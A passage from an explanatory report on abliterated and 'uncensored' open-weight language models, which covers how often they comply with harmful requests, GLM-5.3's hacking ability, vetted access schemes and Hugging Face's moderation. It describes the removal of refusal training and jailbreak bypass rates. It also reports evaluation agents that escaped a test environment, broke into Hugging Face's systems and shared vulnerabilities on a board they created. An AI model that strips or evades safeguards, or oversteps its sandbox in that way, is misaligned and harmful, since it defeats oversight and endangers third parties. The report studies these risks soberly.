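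Training on the labelled examples sets the matrix W and the weights α, which determine how much each neighbour counts. The network can then use a model's relatives to classify it when its page is uninformative. In tests on the labelled models, the network's precision was 98.85%, compared with 82.6% for a search for suspicious words.

The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored. When the researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to a sample of models, the uncensored ones replied without a typical refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the safeguarded ones.

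In Lin and colleagues' study, "uncensored" covers much more than "abliterated". They could attribute only 548 of the models, fewer than 5%, to abliteration. That is a minimum, because another 8,647 were compressed copies, some of which may descend from abliterated models. Their definition also includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without any moderation. Seven original releases by Mistral and EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, and nobody had removed safeguards from them.

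The researchers searched directories of AI websites for services and identified the models they ran from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. They confirmed that 52 websites used uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual storytelling, with some sites offering more than one. They also found 229 programs on GitHub that used uncensored models, most of them for harmless purposes such as processing documents.

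Lin and colleagues write of hundreds of malicious applications in their abstract, but by their own classification only 57 offered a malicious service (43 websites and 14 GitHub programs). That count treats all erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious, although much of it is legal in many countries. It also includes hacking assistants, which security professionals use too. The most serious case is an erotic role-play site with over 14,000 active users that had reportedly offered prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The site banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users tried to get round the ban. The site ran two uncensored models under new names, and Lin and colleagues don't describe either as abliterated.

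About 71% of the 52 websites also let users choose safeguarded or closed models, so a harmful text from a site that offers an uncensored model did not necessarily come from that model.

The researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, including WormGPT. Its seller claimed to use GPT-J-6B, the model that Mithril edited for PoisonGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained to newcomers how to set up their own model. These listings are good evidence that people with criminal aims want such models, but they don't show how many bought one or what the buyers then did.

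The police, court and threat-intelligence reports available for 2025 and 2026 don't fill that gap for abliterated models. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't separate altered models from ordinary chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the company's threat-intelligence staff have found people misusing AI for surveillance and for developing conventional weapons, but the summary doesn't name any abliterated model. NPR's reporting had turned up only anecdotes.

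No public case supports the claim that abliterated models are already causing serious crime. Part of the reason may be that nobody but the user has logs of what a downloaded model is used for. Investigators may learn which model an offender used only if they seize the computer and think to check. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no such crime has occurred.

### What altered models answer in tests

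Tests can at least show how a model would respond to an offender. In its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, first run in 2026, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were copies that other people had stripped of their safety training and published for download. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The unaltered models did not reliably refuse. Across all 27, 57% of replies were full refusals, and another 15% warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Presenting the same request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Each model got one message per request, with no follow-up or jailbreak, so a persistent user would probably have got more out of the unaltered models, but not out of the stripped model that had already complied every time.

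The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified, and two altered models are too few to represent thousands. However, its results agree with Orr's, which came from a different set of requests.

Anthropic tested a far more capable model, GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026. Within weeks, the start-up Abliteration was selling an altered version. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The range covers several techniques, so it doesn't show how much removing refusal from the weights would add.

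These rates are worrying because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. According to Vonk's summary of the analysis in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, a working attack on a known software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

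Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts meets it. The result was still the best Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed those of the leading closed models.

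### From an answer to added harm

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers requests instead of refusing them. When an altered model complies, it adds to the harm in the world only if the original model would have refused, the answer works, the user acts on it, and the user couldn't have got the same help as easily elsewhere.

Suppose an original model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and an abliterated copy answers 90. If half of the 70 extra answers are wrong or too vague to use, 35 remain. If a search engine or another chatbot would have supplied 25 of those, the alteration has added ten useful answers. The number of crimes that follow depends on who receives them. A test that reports only the rise from 20% to 90% doesn't measure how many of the extra answers are usable, how many were available elsewhere, or how many lead to crimes.

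Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much help models give beyond an ordinary web search. For each request, its testers collected what a competent person could find by searching the web in a comparable time, then graded how far the model's reply went beyond it. About a third of replies gave real help that the search did not. For weapons capable of mass casualties, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information. Only two of the 27 had been stripped of their safety training, so at least 13 of those 15 still had theirs.

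The organisation also argues that a model can do harm over a long conversation without giving any one decisive answer, by correcting small misunderstandings, settling doubts and encouraging someone who is becoming radicalised. If that is right, a test that grades single replies underestimates the harm from any model that never ends such a conversation, and an abliterated model is the least likely to end it. The pilot didn't test long conversations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

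Some models refuse so little that abliteration has little to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits. Abliteration could hardly have made GLM-5.2 more willing to do SaferAI's tasks. Any added danger there came from releasing a capable model whose safeguards didn't cover hacking, and counting abliterated copies wouldn't measure it.

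Abliteration increases compliance most in models that refuse well after extensive safety training. Two abliterated models with the same compliance rate can therefore have changed by very different amounts from their originals.

### Warnings and the interests behind them

Warnings about altered models became more common in 2026 as open models improved. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) pointed out that anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

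Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the danger. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics replied that such protections become harder to enforce once others can download the model. This applies most clearly to screening and monitoring, which run alongside the model, so people with their own copy can leave them out. The trained refusals come with the weights, but abliteration removes them.

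*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and British test of Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, as evidence against the warnings. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This was reassuring about Kimi K3 in July, but GLM-5.3's results on the same benchmark in September make it much less reassuring about open models in general.

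Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made a different objection on 6 October. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to it, which he considers a weakness in the case for banning open models (reported in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence against longer-term predictions, because investigations take months and victims usually can't tell which model, if any, helped to write the code.

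An October 2026 article by the news site Newsroom America contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more American open models. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the processors on which people run open ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that openness prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, a reason that doesn't depend on either business. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who defend computer systems.

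These warnings are forecasts, and none of them documents a crime. The tests behind them support the claim that a skilled attacker could get useful help from GLM-5.3, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this will happen or whether attackers will use a ready-made abliterated copy.

### Would offenders have managed anyway?

The central dispute is whether the published copies cause misuse that wouldn't happen without them. Arditi and colleagues' argument for publishing their method, if extended to finished copies, implies that a determined offender who couldn't find an abliterated model would make one. That is plausible for an organised group, because automatic tools exist and abliterating even a model as large as GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200.

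The opposing argument is that once an edited model is released, people who don't know how to run an editing tool can download the finished file, and people who can't run a large model can pay a website that does. Even a small technical obstacle can deter someone with a weak motive or a brief impulse.

Lin and colleagues' evidence partly supports both sides. Website operators have enough skill to run a model for thousands of customers, and many could presumably have altered one themselves, but most chose models that somebody else had published. This saved them time and money, which is a smaller effect than making the service possible. Their customers needed no skill, so the published models benefited people who would never have visited Hugging Face. Experienced users also taught newcomers through forum listings, which makes it harder to separate people who can alter a model from people who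 can't.

Download counts can't settle this, because they combine both groups with researchers, hobbyists and automatic systems. Better case records would help. Police could record which model file an offender used and compare its digital fingerprint with those of published copies, to establish whether the offender downloaded it ready-made or altered it. They would also need to record the offender's technical skill and what the offender had tried first. A few dozen such cases would be more informative than compliance tests.

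An experiment could measure the obstacle directly. Researchers could choose a harmless task, train a model to refuse it, and randomly assign beginners to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Search | A search engine only |
| Original | The model that refuses |
| Do it yourself | The same model's weights and the public tools for altering it |
| Ready-made | A finished copy that no longer refuses |

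The gap between the last two groups would measure the effect of publishing finished copies, and the gap between the original and ready-made groups would measure the effect of removing refusal by any route. Repeating the experiment with experienced programmers would test whether the first gap disappears for them, as it should if the argument about determined offenders is right. It wouldn't measure criminal motivation, which no ethics board would allow researchers to create.

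A third source of evidence would be a sudden change in supply. If a hosting site withdrew the popular edited copies of one model while the original weights and the editing tools stayed available, researchers could check whether services using those copies declined or made replacements. This test would work only if the copies were hard to find elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the uncensored models they studied, about a third, were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

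### Different names for the same weights

People who want an abliterated model for legitimate work may learn little about a file from its name on the download page. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, published on Hugging Face in 2026, compares 23 popular or recent versions of one small Google model. The tester compared every block of weights with the original's, ran ability tests, and gave each version 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Another language model judged the replies.

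Sixteen of the 23 were simple abliterations, three combined abliteration with further training, and four hadn't had their refusal direction removed. The table shows the original and six of the versions.

| Version | Harmful requests answered, of 400 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Identical pair, first name | 397 | 88.3% | 83.9% |
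| Identical pair, second name | 394 | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Near-identical pair, first name | 232 | 66.4% | 76.5% |
| Near-identical pair, second name | 232 | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| Described as uncensored | 123 | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Most downloaded | 288 | 66.0% | 71.5% |

The weights of the first pair match bit for bit. One publisher credits the other, so a careful reader could have found out that the models were the same. The weights of the second pair match to within rounding, and neither page mentions the other. Abliterlitics also calls two other groups of models "identical", but the versions in those groups changed the same blocks of weights by different amounts and behaved quite differently.

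A researcher who tested both models in a pair to check that a result held for more than one abliterated model would have tested the same model twice. Identical weights scored 397 and 394 on harmful requests and differed by 0.4 points in mathematics, so gaps that small between any two versions could be noise and are not evidence of a real difference. The tester attributes the difference in refusals to the models' behaviour near the threshold for refusing, but the weights are the same, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in rounding during the run or in the judging.

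The version described as uncensored answered the same number of harmful requests as the original. Its publisher had made slight changes to more than half of the blocks of weights, which left refusal intact. Anyone who used it to study a model without refusals would mistakenly have studied one that still refused.

The most downloaded version was among the most damaged. It had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next, which wasn't an abliteration. Its mathematics score had dropped by 21 points, and 24 of its 400 replies to harmful requests were blank. Abliterlitics attributes its popularity to a well-known jailbreaker's following and to the story that an AI agent had built it. There are no data to test that explanation, but people clearly didn't choose it for its ability.

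This also affects how well download counts measure danger. The most downloaded version complied with 27% of requests about chemical and biological harm, while eight less popular versions complied with over 90%. The overall figures are also misleading because 100 of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text, and the original model complied with all of them. It complied with only 23 of the other 300.

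Publishers' figures for how far a modified model departs from the original are hard to compare. One page listed a KL divergence of 0.0006, while Abliterlitics measured 0.0536, about 89 times as much. Most of the other publishers who gave a figure reported a larger divergence than Abliterlitics found. Different prompts and formulas probably explain much of this, so a difference between two pages' figures may reflect how each was measured. Abliterlitics also describes its own mistakes. In one early run, 108 of the original model's replies were blank because of connection failures that the software had recorded as successes.

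Unlike Mithril with PoisonGPT, the publishers of these Gemma models show no sign of trying to deceive anyone. People copied, recompressed and renamed files without updating the descriptions.

### Grok in May 2025

People can also wrongly believe that a company has steered a model. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. It also treated a riddle about buried treasure as a reference to a South African political chant.

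Tim Kellogg, a programmer, wrote in a Bluesky thread that the behaviour was "almost identical" to Golden Gate Claude's. He suggested that xAI had found the pattern of neurons for the subject and turned it up, and wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation". He thought the change would take a day or two.

xAI gave a different explanation. It said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. If so, nobody had touched the model's activations or weights.

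Each of Kellogg's arguments fits a prompt at least as well as steering, although his comparison was a reasonable first guess. An instruction can make a model return to a subject in every reply. Louapre later found that a one-line prompt made a model talk about the Eiffel Tower more consistently than steering did. Changing a prompt also takes minutes rather than days. In hindsight, the reply about HBO hints at a prompt too, because Grok answered the question normally and then changed the subject, whereas Golden Gate Claude put bridge bricks and seawater into the pretzel recipe itself. But other Grok replies ignored the question completely, so the transcripts alone weren't enough to tell a prompt from steering.

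If Grok's weights had been public, outsiders could have run them under a different system prompt to see whether the model still kept bringing up the same topic. Grok ran on xAI's servers, so only xAI could make that comparison, and the public had to rely on the company's account of its mistake.

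## Less restricted models for vetted users only

xAI gave outsiders no way to check its account of Grok. Other developers offer vetted access, lifting some of a model's safeguards for people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

Besides training a model to refuse some requests, many developers run classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and replies and can block an answer. A developer can switch off a classifier without changing the model. The trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so reducing them usually requires changing the weights.

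| Version | Difference from the public version | Users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, as tested by the UK government | Cyber safeguards off; unclear whether the weights differ | Government evaluators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | Cyber filters off; same model | Approved defenders |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | Further training, so different weights | Approved defenders doing advanced work |
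| Claude Mythos 5 | Cyber filters off; same model | Anthropic's security partners |
| GLM-5.3 before its weights came out | Early access; no less restricted version documented | Selected security partners |

### Testing a model with its safeguards off

When a public chatbot fails a hacking test, the tester may not know whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard stopped it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Anthropic said at the launch that classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress in tests of offensive hacking. An outsider who tested only Fable 5 would have given it a score of zero, although Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity.

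The UK's AI Security Institute avoids this problem by testing models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated computing cost of $50.

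Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability but don't establish that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

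Testing the public version could not have revealed how far the underlying ability had advanced. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on the institute's earlier and easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Such ability matters even while safeguards hold, because someone may later bypass them or publish an equally capable open model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

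Evaluators also need the filters off to compare closed models fairly with open ones, which people can run without filters. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) switched off closed models' filters to measure their abilities, then switched them on again to measure their safeguards. On a test of building attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and the open GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place and tested no abliterated versions, so refusals could still have lowered some scores.

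An evaluator depends on the developer to set up the right version. A configuration problem kept the UK institute from verifying OpenAI's final safeguards when it tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber: a retrained model

People who test a company's defences take many of the same steps as an attacker, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. OpenAI began offering identity-based access in February 2026 and expanded its Daybreak programme to two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further.

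OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters added half a percentage point, and retraining the model added another 93 points, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from the model. OpenAI built the test to measure what the retraining had changed, and the filters may matter much more on other requests. The company acknowledges that the filters can block legitimate defensive work.

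The figures also make the UK institute's comparison harder to interpret. "Safeguards disabled" could mean that OpenAI switched off only its classifiers. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed on Zero Energy partly because it refused some steps. The institute could check its transcripts for refusals.

A completion rate, like a compliance rate, doesn't measure whether the answers work. OpenAI also gives no completion rate for plainly malicious requests, so it is unclear how well the retrained model distinguishes them from a professional's. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without triggering the Mac's password prompts, while the other three versions refused. Either a security tester or a thief might need such a tool, and OpenAI relies mainly on vetting to tell them apart.

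The retraining had mixed effects on ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on the Chrome test within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. As with abliteration, a change meant to reduce refusals can affect how well a model does other work, and some defenders may do better with the version that refuses more.

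OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. Google fixed the first, a high-severity flaw with a public identification number, so outsiders can check that result. They can't yet check most of the other findings, which include more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that OpenAI doesn't name. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't completed in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the early testers and which of their comments to publish.

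Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak if they do authorised security work. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use, restricts what they may do and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI rates the model "High" for cyber risk, below its "Critical" level, and promised to publish a system card with further evaluations later.

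Vetting users doesn't remove the danger that a model acts outside its task. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two OpenAI employees said at a security conference that the agents had shared information about vulnerabilities on a message board they had created. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The company advises Daybreak customers to isolate their agents from production systems and the open internet, and to review actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out.

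### Mythos 5: the same model without the cyber filters

Anthropic's Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5. When a classifier flags a Fable 5 user's request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 answers cybersecurity requests itself. Because the weights are the same, researchers can attribute a difference between the two products to the classifiers, which they couldn't do with GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol.

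Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* puts the group at roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic planned to add partners in consultation with the US government and then let security organisations apply. It also planned a separate programme for a small number of biology researchers, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

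The company keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for attacks and wrongly blocked requests. It says it logs every time a person views the data, doesn't train new models on it and almost always deletes it when the 30 days end. Keeping traffic lets a developer investigate an approved user who turns out to be an attacker, but customers must trust the developer with details of their own unfixed weaknesses.

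The published results for Mythos 5 cover biology as well as hacking. Anthropic's protein designers used it to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, and 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. These results come from Anthropic's own staff, and further laboratory work is needed to show whether any candidate becomes a drug.

In a later post on its classifiers, Anthropic explains why it blocks professional security work in Fable 5. Authorised security tests can include breaking into systems, raising one's privileges and writing exploits. Whether these are legitimate depends on who does them and with whose permission, which a classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably establish. Anthropic therefore expects to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". It also deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that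 fewer dangerous ones get through.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai used vetted access as a temporary stage before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, and that selected security partners would test the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

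Sources disagree about when the wait for GLM-5.3's weights ended. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) gives 28 August, while *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, from the Italian company noze, gives 25 August. A Hugging Face page offering a copy with its refusals removed was last updated on 29 August, so altered copies appeared within one to four days. The start-up Abliteration released its commercial version on 31 August. The labels on these versions don't prove that the edits worked, but Anthropic later found in tests that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass.

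The extra work on refusals therefore offered little protection against anyone willing to use an altered copy. Z.ai had also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It could enforce that only on its own service and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

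The delay could still help by giving partners time to fix security flaws the models find before the weights come out, which would leave attackers with fewer to exploit. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. Two weeks is a short time to fix them, and it is unclear how many anyone fixed during the delay.

### Who gets access and who decides

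Unlike publishing the weights, vetted access leaves the developer in control of the model, and it lets evaluators measure the capabilities that safeguards normally block. But the developer also decides who gets access, so an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and thanked the company for its commitment to testing. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

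The thanks are not evidence that Irregular softened its findings, though a developer can also use high scores to advertise a model. The UK institute, which has no product to sell, also found a sharp rise in ability, which makes the result more credible. But the institute can test a version without safeguards only if the developer supplies one, which limits its independence. By December, it had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expected to test other laboratories' models later.

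Anthropic lets security researchers it hasn't selected report ways of bypassing Fable 5's cyber safeguards through a public programme, and it has asked for outside criticism of its draft scale for rating the severity of each bypass. It also disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards a general bypass in a short test, after participants in an outside bug bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours. These arrangements let outsiders test the filters but not study how Mythos 5 behaves without them.

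Vetting can also leave out defenders who urgently need help. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate. Axios reports that guardrails had stopped leading US models from helping, while The Stack says government restrictions kept Hugging Face from using the newest Claude models. On either account, a well-known company had to use a different model in an emergency. Anthropic says its classifiers aren't meant to block incident response, so any such refusal by Fable 5 would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standard.

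Z.ai used this argument to promote GLM-5.3. It said small security teams and open-source developers shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers, and offered to audit selected open-source projects. OpenAI replies that it is "democratizing access" for defenders. Individuals can apply, and companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike can build its models into products for their own customers. This reaches more people, but a small team that buys such a product still depends on OpenAI and the vendor. And Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most defenders, completed only 2% of the advanced requests.

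Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so OpenAI has good reason to withhold the names of affected products for a time. That doesn't justify delaying a system card, or withholding figures on how often the company rejects applicants and catches approved users misusing the model. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works. VKTR links to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model days after its launch. If the report is right, restricting access doesn't guarantee that only approved people can use the model.

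Vetting also gives defenders only a temporary lead. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. By early May, GPT-5.5 had completed the UK institute's earlier network attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That difference could easily be due to chance. By the end of August, anyone with enough computing power could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Approved defenders therefore had less than five months to find and fix flaws before a similarly capable model was available without vetting.

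## Rules and proposed norms for release

Someone who uploads altered weights for anyone to download can't turn people down or cut them off later, as a developer with a vetting scheme can. Any limit on who gets the file has to come from the hosting site, the original model's licence or the law. So far, the hosting site's rules have had the most visible effect.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The clause, which ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* reproduces, doesn't mention models with their refusals removed. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards isn't necessarily designing it for hacking. The Swiss court's researchers, for example, made the same kind of edit to translate criminal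 rulings.

The ban on generating malicious code is hard to apply to language models. Many ordinary models will write malware for a user who phrases the request well, so a ban on every model that can do this would cover much of the site. If the ban covers only models made for that purpose, moderators have to judge a model's purpose mainly from its publisher's description.

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes another clause, which requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimise the risk that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. In one place ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. Where it does apply, ordinary abliteration is hard to reconcile with it, because a publisher who removes refusal in general and adds no other protection has taken no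 obvious step to reduce that risk. The two stripped models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with nearly every request.

Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. According to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, the company can also moderate kinds of content that its policy doesn't list. It could therefore restrict abliterated models without first writing a rule about them.

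Automatic checks are little help in detecting abliterated models. The security firm Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans can find a harmful program hidden in a model's files, but an abliterated model would normally pass because its weights are only numbers, and any malware appears later, when a user asks the model to write it.

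### The model removed in October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker reported the removal on 11 November, the same publisher still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site. Visitors had to accept conditions to download it, and the publisher claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The publisher also offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another open model.

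Other publishers' models stayed on Hugging Face with equally explicit descriptions. One page described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) in tests. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model marketed for attacks but not the others, and got no answer.

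It is therefore unclear whether the company was enforcing a rule about marketing, responding to a complaint or acting on something else. If it was enforcing a marketing rule, a publisher can easily get around it by shortening the model's name and uploading the same weights again. The rule would still have some value, because a name that advertises offensive hacking attracts people who want to do it, and a moderator can check a name in seconds.

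A rule about names can't distinguish capable models from weak ones. A small model advertised as a hacking tool may be almost useless, whereas a plainly named copy of GLM-5.3 could keep most of the original's ability to build exploits. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

Stokel-Walker thinks Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the company's handling of these models more important. As a chipmaker, Nvidia has a commercial interest in a wide choice of open models, and possibly also in avoiding a scandal.

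### Copies that survive a removal

After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to recreate the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reports that more than 5,000 of these models then reappeared on Hugging Face.

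Hugging Face's removals were incomplete too. After journalists exposed tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, the company removed some of the tools, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others in June 2026. Most of the users identified in the earlier investigation still had accounts.

Some people are already archiving language models in case hosting sites remove them. LibreAGI is a members-only site for sharing open-weight models over BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central server. According to *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the software library PyTorch, 23 of the 33 entries in the site's public catalogue on 30 November were abliterated models. Members earn credit for sharing files, and they earn four times the basic rate if only one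 copy of a model exists.

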